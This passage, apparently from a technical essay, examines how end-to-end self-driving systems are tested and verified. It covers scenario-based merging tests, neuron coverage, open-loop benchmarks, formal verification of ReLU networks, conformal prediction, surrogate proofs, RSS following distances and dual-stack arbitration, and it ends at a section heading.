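In the merging scenario, the car under test approaches a main road where it has to give way. It is $x_e$ metres from the merge point and travels at speed $v_e$. Another car approaches along the main road at the speed limit $v_l$, $x_a$ metres from the merge point. A third car stands still $x_f$ metres beyond the merge point. For given distances, these speeds of the other two cars are the worst case, since the arriving car can't legally go faster and the car in front can't go slower.

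Three functions describe how the tested car can brake and accelerate. $B(v)$ is the distance the car needs to stop from speed $v$. $T(x,v)$ is the time it takes to cover $x$ metres when it accelerates from speed $v$, and $V(x,v)$ is the speed it has reached by then.

The car can wait, which is safe if $B(v_e)\le x_e$. It can also go, if both gaps are long enough. While it accelerates to the merge point, the arriving car covers $v_l\,T(x_e,v_e)$ metres, and then needs room to brake behind it. The merged car in turn has to stop before it reaches the stationary one. The smallest safe gaps are therefore

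$$\hat x_a=v_l\,T(x_e,v_e)+B(v_l),\qquad \hat x_f=B\big(V(x_e,v_e)\big).$$

This version comes from a companion paper by Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*. (The simpler condition in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* leaves out the arriving car's braking distance.)

In the companion paper, researchers measured these functions for InterFuser, an open end-to-end system. InterFuser needs 1.9 metres to stop from 4 m/s, so they started it 1.9 metres from the merge point, a distance it covers in about 0.38 seconds. An arriving car at 5 m/s travels 1.9 metres in that time and needs another 2.3 metres to brake, so $\hat x_a$ is 4.2 metres. The other gap, $\hat x_f$, is about 2.3 metres. These distances are short because InterFuser never drives faster than 5 m/s.

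If the arriving car is instead 25 metres away and the stationary car 280, the acceleration that worked in the hardest case still works, with far more room to spare. A rational car that passes at $(\hat x_a,\hat x_f)$ therefore passes whenever both distances are at least as large. With ten values for each distance, one test replaces 100.

InterFuser did not behave like this. With the stationary car at least 40 metres away and the arriving car at 7.5 metres, InterFuser pulled out and the arriving car hit it in 64 of 65 runs, although a safe merge was possible. When the arriving car was at 10 metres or more, InterFuser merged safely almost every time. But with the arriving car at 25 metres and the stationary car at 280 metres, the arriving car hit it in one of five runs, even though all the runs with the stationary car closer had gone well.

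### Tests of eight systems

Li and colleagues' method, critical configuration testing, concentrates on tests near the boundary between waiting and going. A safe response always exists, so a crash can't be blamed on the test. Other methods often create tests with no safe response. A manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by a tool called AV-Fuzzer attributed 151 to the other vehicles.

The researchers applied the method in simulation to four modular systems (Apollo, Autoware and the built-in drivers of the Carla and LGSVL simulators) and four end-to-end ones (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). The scenarios were merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. Li and colleagues sort the failures into classes. A transition failure is an unsafe decision near the point where the car should switch from waiting to going. An irrational safety failure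 occurs when a system fails an easier test after passing a harder one.

| System | Design | Transition failures, lowest to highest scenario | Irrational safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 0.8–55.4% | 3.9% (lane change) |
| Autoware | Modular | 16.7–61.2% | None reported |
| Carla | Modular | 9.0–47.5% | None reported |
| LGSVL | Modular | 10.5–58.1% | None reported |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 5.1–65.5% | 1.7% (merging), 3.8% (lane change) |
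| MILE | End-to-end | 9.5–60.3% | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 6.8–71.5% | 4.2% (merging) |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 2.5% (merging only) | 4.9% (merging) |

The highest transition figures all come from junctions with yield signs. Many of the failures there were not crashes, because the test also fails a run if two vehicles are in the junction at once.

Some systems failed a scenario regardless of the distances. MILE, Transfuser, LMDrive and the modular Autoware never changed lanes. LMDrive often turned right at junctions when its route went straight on. Apollo, unlike most of the systems, was too cautious, and waited in 12.7 per cent of merging tests when it could safely have gone.

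The irrational failures matter most for the shortcut of running only the hardest test and skipping the rest. All four end-to-end systems had such failures, as did one of the four modular ones. Some may be due to chance, because the simulator can produce different sensor data for the same situation. When InterFuser merged from a standstill, with the arriving car 15 to 30 metres away and the stationary one at least 40, four of 260 runs ended in a crash. A system with the same 1.5 per cent chance of crashing in every run would produce much the same pattern. It would also pass the hardest test five times in a row 93 per cent of the time, so the tester would still be wrong to skip the rest.

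Chance can't explain every difference between similar tests, though. In one lane-change test, the arriving car was level with the conflict point and the stationary car was 360 metres away. InterFuser hit the arriving car in all five runs. With the stationary car at 320 or 400 metres, InterFuser waited safely in all five. LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away, but when the researchers added a second car 10 metres behind the first, it waited for both.

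A system can also pass a hard test for a bad reason. InterFuser and MILE did well in the traffic-light tests, which begin as the light turns yellow, usually crossing the junction in time. When tested with a light that was already red, both drove through it. Transfuser always stopped at the yellow light, but with a top speed of 4 m/s it could not have crossed the 20-metre junction in the five seconds available.

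None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 m/s when the test began at that speed than when it began at 30 m/s and the car slowed to 27.5 m/s. In another test, the Carla driver started 11.05 metres from a junction at 5 m/s, reached 6.3 m/s after 2.7 metres, and crossed safely. When a new test started from that second position and speed, with the arriving car where it had been at that moment, the Carla driver accelerated less and crashed.

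One likely cause is that many driving systems use earlier frames or control errors as well as the current situation, and a test that begins halfway through a manoeuvre starts without that history. A tester could include the history in the state $q_i$, but would then have many more states to cover.

### What carries over to newer systems

Anyone can download these systems, and the four end-to-end ones date from 2024 or earlier and drive no faster than 6.5 m/s (23 km/h). The percentages also depend on which distances the researchers chose. They can't be used to estimate how often a Waymo or a Tesla would fail an easy test, and outsiders can't run the same experiment on either. The results do show that driving systems aren't automatically rational, so a developer who wants to skip the easy cases has to provide evidence that their system is.

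Li and colleagues go further and conclude that strong safety guarantees seem impossible unless developers design systems to be rational and determinate. That conclusion is too strong for evidence from random sampling, because a fleet's crash rate over a fair sample of ordinary miles is a valid estimate whether or not the cars are rational. Their argument does apply to safety cases that rely on selected hard scenarios, as most track and simulator testing does. They also find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality by design in an end-to-end system.

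Newer research models have similar problems. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested six learned systems and a rule-based one in Carla, changing one measured factor at a time. In one series, the gap between two parked cars shrank from 3.64 metres to zero. TFv6, the best of the learned systems overall, performed well in this series. It stopped in all 12 runs in which the gap was too narrow, and it began to go at a width within 2 centimetres of the width at which it got through cleanly.

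Other results were much less orderly. SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model, drove cleanly through a 2.44-metre gap between a vending machine and street barriers, but needed 3.38 metres between the parked cars. When the task was to turn left across oncoming traffic, TFv6, SimLingo and a third system, BridgeDrive, crashed in easy gaps as well as hard ones. TFv6 also stopped instead of passing a vending machine and two bins in 20 of 36 runs. In some of those runs nothing stuck out into its lane, yet it passed every time when the objects stuck out furthest. Bulat and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so those passes could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the stops when the lane was clear.

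### Counting code and counting neurons

Programmers often measure how thoroughly they have tested a program by code coverage, the share of its lines or branches that the tests have run, because a line that no test has run may contain a bug. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network. The network's code is mostly a fixed series of multiplications and additions that every image goes through, so one photograph of an empty road can bring coverage close to 100 per cent. Covering pairs of scenario parameters avoids this problem, but it measures how varied the tests are, not what happens inside the model.

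Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana (2017) proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore*. Neuron coverage is the share of the network's units, or neurons, that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold $\tau$. If $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for input $x$, the coverage of a test set $X$ is

$$\mathrm{NC}(X)=\frac{\text{number of neurons with } a_n(x)>\tau \text{ for some } x\in X}{\text{number of neurons}}.$$

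*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei, Jana and Ray, 2018) used neuron coverage to choose changes to road images, such as added rain or fog, and found many cases in which driving networks steered wrongly. Images that activated different neurons also tended to produce different steering angles, so the measure captures some variety.

But high neuron coverage doesn't make a test set good. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests designed to raise neuron coverage (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020). These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and led the networks to give a narrower range of answers.

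The comparison with code fails because a neuron's effect depends on how strongly it responds and on what thousands of others are doing, whereas a branch of code either runs or doesn't. Even if each neuron could only be on or off, 1,000 of them would have about $10^{301}$ possible patterns, yet a handful of images might activate every neuron at least once. A more general problem is that coverage measures treat a state as tested once a test has passed through it. The Carla driver, for example, passed safely through a state and then crashed when it started from there.

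### Whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

Developers also rely on similarity when they compare models in open-loop tests and expect the one with the best score to drive best. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for models that other researchers had tested in both open and closed loop. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

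The traditional open-loop score, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, was almost useless for predicting how well a model drove. If lower error meant better driving, the correlation between the two would be near −1. The data for seven models give about −0.14 (the paper prints −0.36), and neither figure differs significantly from zero. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite helps explain this. On nuScenes, a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, scored as well as the best models.

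A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, checks whether a planned four-second path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight models, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score on Bench2Drive. That is a large improvement, but with only eight models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

NAVSIM's collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, a range too narrow to distinguish them well. SafeDrive had the best collision score and came third overall on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its cautious driving, because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving much more than NAVSIM does.

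The closed-loop score is a poor measure of safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for crashes and other violations, so a car can score higher by pushing past an obstacle than by stopping. When the parked cars left too little room, SimLingo touched them in every run and averaged 52.2 points, while the systems that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. NAVSIM would therefore not measure crash risk even if it correlated perfectly with this score.

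Open-loop tests are still useful for rejecting very weak models. On *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark with more varied driving than nuScenes, AD-MLP, a small network with no view of the road, came last in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. But VAD, which had the smallest open-loop path error, did worse than UniAD in closed-loop driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists structural reasons for such reversals. One is that open-loop tests often penalize a sensible path because the human driver chose another. Better scoring can reduce that problem, but it can't show how a model drives after its own errors have taken it off course.

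### Larger models and more data

Developers can reply that these research models are small and were trained on little data. A network trained on a few kinds of obstacle in a simulator may memorise them, while a larger one trained on millions of real clips might learn what free road looks like in general and so treat similar situations alike.

The best evidence for this view comes from Waymo. According to Wang and colleagues, its researchers reported in 2025 that closed-loop failures fell along a predictable curve as they increased computing power within one family of models. The relationship did not hold between different designs. It also describes average failures, which can fall a long way while the remaining failures stay scattered among easy cases.

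In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested consistency more directly, using 100 pairs of routes. The routes in each pair had the same location and traffic but differed in one feature, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. These changes reduced the success rates of seven learned models by an average of 22.8 per cent, relative to their original values. SimLingo's rate fell by 30.6 per cent, from 79.3 to 55.0, despite its pretraining on images and text. Orion's rate fell by only 11.5 per cent, but Orion, which also includes a language model, succeeded on just 52 per cent of the familiar routes.

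In the most extreme change, a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, which had lidar, which a picture shouldn't fool. Failing a harder or stranger scene doesn't violate rationality, which concerns easier scenes, but these failures suggest that the models learned particular patterns rather than a general idea of a blocked road.

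Further training can also remove behaviour that a system already had. Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot with an end-to-end model before and after fine-tuning, meaning extra training on a specific task. In aisles left out of the new training data, the original model stopped in all 15 runs with a blocked gap, but got cleanly through in only 11 of 35 runs with a passable gap. After fine-tuning of the whole network, it got through in all 35 passable runs but hit the obstacle in all 15 blocked ones. An average over the passable runs would have shown the improvement but not the collisions.

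This evidence does not settle whether commercial systems that pass one test would pass similar ones. SimLingo builds on a model with about a billion weights, which is far smaller than NVIDIA's full-size Alpamayo 2 Super but not much smaller than the compressed version for cars. The difference in training data is probably much larger.

A company could test whether its own model reliably passes easier scenarios when it passes harder ones. It would draw random pairs of scenarios in which one is clearly easier than the other, run both, and count how often the model passes the harder one but fails the easier one. If the model passed the harder scenario in 3,000 pairs and also passed the easier one every time, the company could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of these reversals is below about one in 1,000 for that kind of scenario. It would have to repeat the test after each retraining,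 and a rate of one in 1,000 would still be far too high for fatal crashes. But the results would give assessors measured evidence for using a hard test in place of some easy ones.

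## Guarantees from proofs, statistical bounds and run-time checks

A passed test is weak evidence about similar situations, so developers also look for guarantees that cover many situations. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set. A statistical bound limits how often a model errs but doesn't identify the cases where it will. A run-time check leaves the network unchanged and overrides it when its planned path breaks a safety rule.

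### A proof about two neurons

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a statement about a network's output holds for every input in a given set. Most verifiers work on networks of ReLUs, neurons that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$.

Suppose a tiny steering network receives the car's distance $x$ from the middle of the lane, in metres, with negative numbers for the left. It computes how strongly to steer back:

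$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The developer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5 while the car is within a metre of the middle. Testing a thousand values of $x$ would not prove this, because there are infinitely many values between them.

The quickest method works out a range for each neuron and combines the ranges. Both neurons receive numbers between −1 and 1, so both produce numbers between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to prove the limit of 1.5 because the method ignores the fact that when one neuron produces 1, the other produces 0.

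A tighter method keeps track of $x$ by drawing a straight line above each neuron's curve. Between −1 and 1,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le\frac{1+x}{2},\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le\frac{1-x}{2}.$$

Adding the two lines gives $y\le 1$, which proves the claim.

The verifier can also split the problem into cases. If $x$ is positive, only the first neuron is on and $y=x$. If $x$ is negative, only the second is on and $y=-x$. The maximum is 1 in both cases. Enough splitting always settles the question, but $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ on/off patterns, which is about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 neurons.

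*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains its verifier with a similar two-neuron network. The verifier puts off each split for as long as possible, and in the paper's experiments it could ignore many of the neurons. In the worst case, it may still need exponentially many splits (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). The best current tools start with straight-line bounds and split only where those bounds are too loose.

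### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so better programming probably can't remove the exponential worst case. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that always found counterexamples quickly would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

One of these is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. It has true-or-false variables and $n$ clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and asks whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a network. The inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not B" becomes $1-x_B$. For a clause with the three entries $t_1,t_2,t_3$, the network computes

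$$c=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-t_1-t_2-t_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all the clauses. Its output can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches $n$ can solve the puzzle.

The inputs must be exactly 0 or 1, since a clause whose three entries are each one third would otherwise count as true. The formula that Katz and colleagues give for this step doesn't work because it also accepts 0.5. A simple fix is to require $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ to be zero, which for $x$ between 0 and 1 happens only at 0 and 1. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) fixes another gap in the earlier argument by limiting how long the numbers in a counterexample need to be.

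*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-complete even with a single layer, so making the network shallower doesn't help. These results concern the worst case, and many networks used in practice are easier to verify.

### What current tools can prove

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. In early work, proofs about these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three competing tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of about two minutes for each.

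The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results varied greatly with the type of network and the set of inputs:

| Network | Weights | Inputs covered | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
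| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | Up to 76,000 | Changes of one brightness level in 255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Changes of up to 1–15 in each pixel value | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of weights isn't the only difficulty. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many as VGG16, yet the tool left 77 of 200 problems about them unresolved. (ACT, a lower-ranked tool, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs, and the organisers marked ten of ACT's other answers as incorrect.) Vision-language models usually consist of transformers too, and NVIDIA's compressed driving model has about 26,000 times as many weights as the larger of the benchmark's two transformers.

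The sets of inputs are also tiny compared with the changes a car encounters while driving. A car at 25 m/s covers 0.01 millimetres in 0.4 microseconds, so a proof like the ones for indoor objects would stop applying almost immediately. No tool completed a proof for traffic signs, and in 36 of the 45 problems α,β-CROWN found slightly altered signs that the networks misread.

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it become easier, but this lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one design classified 84 per cent of images correctly when trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels, and 57 per cent when trained to withstand eight. The verifier could prove that the correct answer would survive any such change for 66 per cent of images in the first case and 35 per cent in the second.

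Verifiers have bugs as well. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect, and one from the winner. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, although its developers had an AI model write it in two months. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would make it less important who or what wrote the tools.

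A correct proof can also fail to apply to the network running in the car, because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers while the car's computer rounds them. NVIDIA compresses its driving model partly by storing numbers less precisely, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, so a proof about the full-size model wouldn't automatically apply to the compressed one.

### No formula for a pedestrian

The statements about ACAS Xu are easy to write down because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. One statement requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, and the system's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. A verifier can work with these inequalities directly.

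The developer of an end-to-end driving model would like to prove that the car brakes if a pedestrian is in its path. Braking can be defined as a range of outputs, but there is no formula over pixels for the presence of a pedestrian. Such a formula would have to include a child half hidden by a car door and someone in a wheelchair under an umbrella, and exclude a life-size picture of a person on a bus shelter, so it would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

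Developers therefore usually start from a photograph $x_0$ that is known to show a pedestrian. They try to prove that the output stays acceptable for every image $x$ in which no pixel value differs by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{the output is acceptable}.$$

The competition included a problem of this type for a simplified object detector for 52-by-52-pixel images. The task was to prove that at least one of the detector's boxes would keep identifying the same object, and α,β-CROWN did so in 66 of 72 cases.

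Such a proof rules out errors caused by faint noise added to one photograph. If the pedestrian takes half a step to the left, pixels at the edge of her coat may change from 40 to 200, putting the new image far outside the set that the proof covers. Repeating the proof for a million photographs would cover a million small sets of images, but would still leave out nearly everything that a camera might record.

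### Proofs that use generated images

A proof about one image also leaves out what happens after the car acts. To cover a whole drive, researchers replace the camera with a generator, a second network that produces an image from the car's state. If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, such as position and speed, the loop is

$$x_{t+1}=f\big(x_t,\ \pi(g(x_t,z_t))\big),$$

where $g$ is the generator, $z_t$ a few numbers that vary the image's appearance, $\pi$ the driving policy and $f$ the car's physics. The verifier takes a set of starting states and computes a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats this for as many steps as the proof has to cover. If none of these sets includes a collision, no drive from those starting states ends in one.

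This largely avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian in pixels, because the state can include the distance to a pedestrian as a number, such as 12 metres. It also reduces the number of inputs. In one example, where an aircraft uses a camera to steer along a taxiway, the combined generator and controller have four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in appearance.

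However, the proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) states this limit and measures how far each training image lies from the nearest generated one. That check is useful, but it can't detect what the training images themselves lack. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established mathematical model of the range of images a system may meet in the real world. Testers have the same difficulty with lists of driving situations.

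The generated images are also very simple. A generator and controller in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) use greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Small inaccuracies in the computed sets build up from step to step. If each step makes the set 5 per cent wider than necessary, after 20 steps it is about 2.7 times as wide as necessary, and the verifier may be unable to prove that a safe system is safe.

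*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) reduces this problem by leaving out $z_t$, so that each state produces exactly one image. The proof therefore covers only one appearance of each state. If the state records only position and speed, the guarantee doesn't cover a wet road or a different coat. The paper's experiments cover four control tasks.

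### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses only a model's outputs, so it works for a network of any size. Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, offer it as an alternative to proof. Ladner and colleagues note that NNV's version scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Suppose a model predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second, and the developer wants to know how much room to leave for errors. In the version called split conformal prediction, the developer sets aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training. For each case $i$, the error $s_i$ is the distance between the predicted and the actual position. The developer chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one in place $k$ as the margin $q$:

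$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad q=s_{(k)},\qquad P(s_{n+1}\le q)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 999 cases and a miss rate of 1 per cent, $k$ is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 metres, a circle of that radius around the predicted position has at least a 99 per cent chance of containing the next pedestrian.

The only assumption is that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, and in 990 of them it is no larger than $q$. The margin is valid however complicated the network is. It is valid even if the network is bad, though it would then probably be too large to be useful.

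Driving data easily violates this assumption. Cases from summer aren't exchangeable with cases from winter, and a thousand frames of the same pedestrian are much weaker evidence than frames of a thousand different pedestrians. The car's own behaviour can also change the data. If it leaves more room after calibration, pedestrians may step out more often, and the errors measured during calibration would then no longer represent later ones.

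The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. If 90 per cent of pedestrians appear in daylight and the circle misses 0.1 per cent of those, it can miss 9.1 per cent of pedestrians at night and still meet the 1 per cent limit. The developer can calibrate separately for night driving, but then needs enough night-time cases.

For very rare errors, the method reaches a floor. The place $k$ can't be larger than $n$, so

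$$\alpha\ge\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A miss rate of one in a million therefore needs at least 999,999 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the margin equals the largest error in the set, so a single mislabelled pedestrian could make it hundreds of metres wide. For a model that makes ten predictions a second, this rate still allows a miss every 28 hours on average. Most misses wouldn't cause a crash, but conformal prediction doesn't show how many would.

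### Proving a stand-in with QuantiVA

QuantiVA, a verification method for driving systems, combines sampling with a proof about a much smaller network. Its developers tested it on InterFuser, the end-to-end system that crashed in some easy merges, in the Carla simulator. They described traffic scenarios with 12 parameters, eight of them for the weather. Let $\theta$ be one setting of the parameters and $\rho(\theta)$ the smallest distance between InterFuser's car and any other road user during the simulation. A run is safe if $\rho(\theta)$ is at least 0.2 metres.

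$\rho$ has no known formula, and computing a single value requires a simulation that takes more than two minutes. The researchers therefore trained a surrogate $f$, a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, to predict $\rho$ from the parameters. The surrogate is small enough for a verifier to analyze, and its inputs are quantities like speed and rainfall instead of pixels.

The surrogate makes errors, so the method has to allow for them. Let $\lambda$ be the largest difference between $f$ and $\rho$ in a random sample of runs. If the sample is large enough, then with 99.9 per cent confidence

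$$P\big(|f(\theta)-\rho(\theta)|>\lambda\big)\le 0.01.$$

The verifier then tries to prove that $f(\theta)-\lambda\ge 0.2$ for every setting. If the proof succeeds, InterFuser keeps its distance in at least 99 per cent of the settings. The sample size follows from the formula for failure-free miles in *Driving to Safety*. Since $0.99^{688}$ is just below 0.001, 688 runs are enough, provided the researchers didn't also use them to train the surrogate.

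The researchers examined nine cases. The proof worked for the full range of parameters in two of them, one with emergency braking and one in which the car follows a pedestrian. In three more, no sampled run broke the 0.2-metre limit, but the proof failed for at least part of the range. QuantiVA found unsafe runs in the other four.

To check the results, the researchers searched for failures in the braking and pedestrian-following scenarios with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most dangerous settings. The search found none in the parts that QuantiVA had proved safe. In one case with only the weaker guarantee, 6 of 3,150 runs were unsafe, consistent with a limit of 1 per cent.

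A large $\lambda$ can be a sign that the driving model behaves unpredictably. In one emergency-braking case $\lambda$ was 8.21, so the surrogate had to predict a gap of at least 8.41 metres before the proof could count a setting as safe. The researchers found that InterFuser's behaviour was hard to predict because it sometimes stopped for a red light that was still far away, though those runs would have passed an ordinary collision test.

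The proof is weaker than it sounds, though. If 688 random runs are all safe, the tester can already claim with 99.9 per cent confidence, without a surrogate, that at most 1 per cent of settings are unsafe. Proving a property of the surrogate adds a safety margin in metres and a map of the settings where that margin is thin, but it doesn't lower the 1 per cent bound. The margin and map are probably more useful to engineers than to a regulator.

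A limit of 1 per cent is also too high for a performance guarantee. If a car meets a comparable emergency every 10,000 miles, that limit allows one unsafe encounter per million miles from this scenario alone. American drivers have 0.77 reported injuries per million miles from all causes. Many unsafe encounters would injure nobody, but there are also many other scenarios. The tests already took an average of 390 hours of simulation per scenario. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 6.9 million runs, or about 31 years if they were run one after another. Even then, the limit would apply to the share of the simulator's parameter settings that turn out unsafe, not the share of real emergencies.

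### A safe following distance

A run-time check doesn't require anyone to analyse the network. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that engineers at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye published in 2017, defines when a car is too close to others and how it must respond. Its best-known rule sets the minimum distance to the car ahead:

$$d_{\min}=\max\!\left(0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

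Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is now the rear car's response time, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$. The rear car then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$.

Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. In the worst case, the rear car covers 12.75 metres before it starts to brake and has reached 26 m/s by then. It needs another 56.3 metres to stop. The front car stops within 39.1 metres. The required distance is

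$$12.75+56.3-39.1\approx 30\text{ metres}.$$

If the check enforces this distance, the car will not run into the one ahead, whatever path the network proposes. The guarantee still holds after the network is retrained, because the formula does not depend on the network. No proof about a large driving model provides a comparable guarantee. Other rules in the set cover sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked.

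The assumptions are about the world outside the network. A developer can test some of them on a track, but if worn tyres reduce the car's braking to 5 m/s², it needs 41 metres instead of 30. Assuming a higher braking rate for the front car makes the rule safer but requires a longer gap, which other drivers tend to move into.

### When the check is wrong

The formula uses the distance and speed of the car ahead, which come from sensors and usually another neural network. If that network overestimates the front car's speed by 10 per cent, the check accepts a gap of 22 metres when 30 are needed. If it misses a pedestrian, the check won't trigger braking for them. Using a separate sensor such as radar helps, because its errors are less likely to coincide with the camera's.

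Waymo's cars have a separate checking layer, but some have still entered closed freeway lanes. A rule against entering closed lanes can't stop a car that hasn't recognised the closure, and Waymo named failure to recognise closures as one possible cause of the entries in May.

A check can also override good driving. Suppose a car travelling at 28 m/s pulls in 15 metres ahead of the one in the example. The formula requires 20 metres, so a strict check would brake at 6 m/s² after half a second. But the other car is pulling away at 3 m/s, so the gap would be long enough within two seconds without braking. A good driver would just ease off the accelerator, which is also safer for anyone following closely behind. Fixed rules would also cause trouble at Elluswamy's puddle, since a check that forbids entering the oncoming lane forbids the sensible way round it.

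Unnecessary braking can cancel out the benefit of a run-time check. Suppose a network would cause one serious crash per million miles, and the check prevents 90 per cent of those crashes but brakes hard unnecessarily once every 10,000 miles. In a million miles, it prevents 0.9 crashes on average and brakes unnecessarily 100 times. If more than 0.9 per cent of those unnecessary brakings cause an equally serious crash, the car is safer without the check. Developers therefore have to test the check in ordinary driving as well as in dangerous situations, to measure both how often it brakes unnecessarily and how often it prevents crashes.

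### Choosing between two stacks

In NVIDIA's design for cars, a conventional stack and a reasoning stack based on its learned model each produce a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's account of a company talk. If the learned model proposes a dangerous path, the car can follow the conventional stack's path instead of stopping in its lane, as it would with a check that can only brake.

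How much this helps depends on the arbiter and on how often both stacks fail together. Suppose each stack proposes an unsafe path in one of 10,000 situations. If their failures were independent, both paths would be unsafe in only one of 100 million situations. But in about two of 10,000, exactly one path would be unsafe, and the arbiter would have to choose the other. If it chose wrongly in 1 per cent of these cases, the car would take an unsafe path in two of a million situations, 200 times as often as both stacks fail together.

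The failures won't be fully independent either, because a dirty camera or a bad map can cause both stacks to fail. If a tenth of each stack's failures come from such shared causes, both paths are unsafe in one of 100,000 situations, and even a perfect arbiter couldn't pick a safe one. With the arbiter's own mistakes included, the car is about eight times safer than with one stack, instead of 10,000 times.

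A developer can estimate the arbiter's error rate by collecting situations in which the two stacks disagree and judging afterwards which path was safer. Disagreements are far more common than crashes, so this takes far fewer miles than measuring the crash rate. The collection won't include situations in which both stacks choose the same wrong path, and finding those still requires testing the whole car. The arbiter might also use warning signals from inside the learned model, if engineers can find reliable ones.

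## Tracing errors to parts of the camera image

A run-time check may stop a car from following a bad path, but to correct the network, an engineer still has to find out what led to that path. The camera image is a natural place to start because people can read it, unlike the network's internal activations. An attribution method produces a map of the parts of the image that most influenced an output. Different methods measure different kinds of influence, so two correct maps of the same decision can mark different parts of the image.

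### Mapping one steering decision

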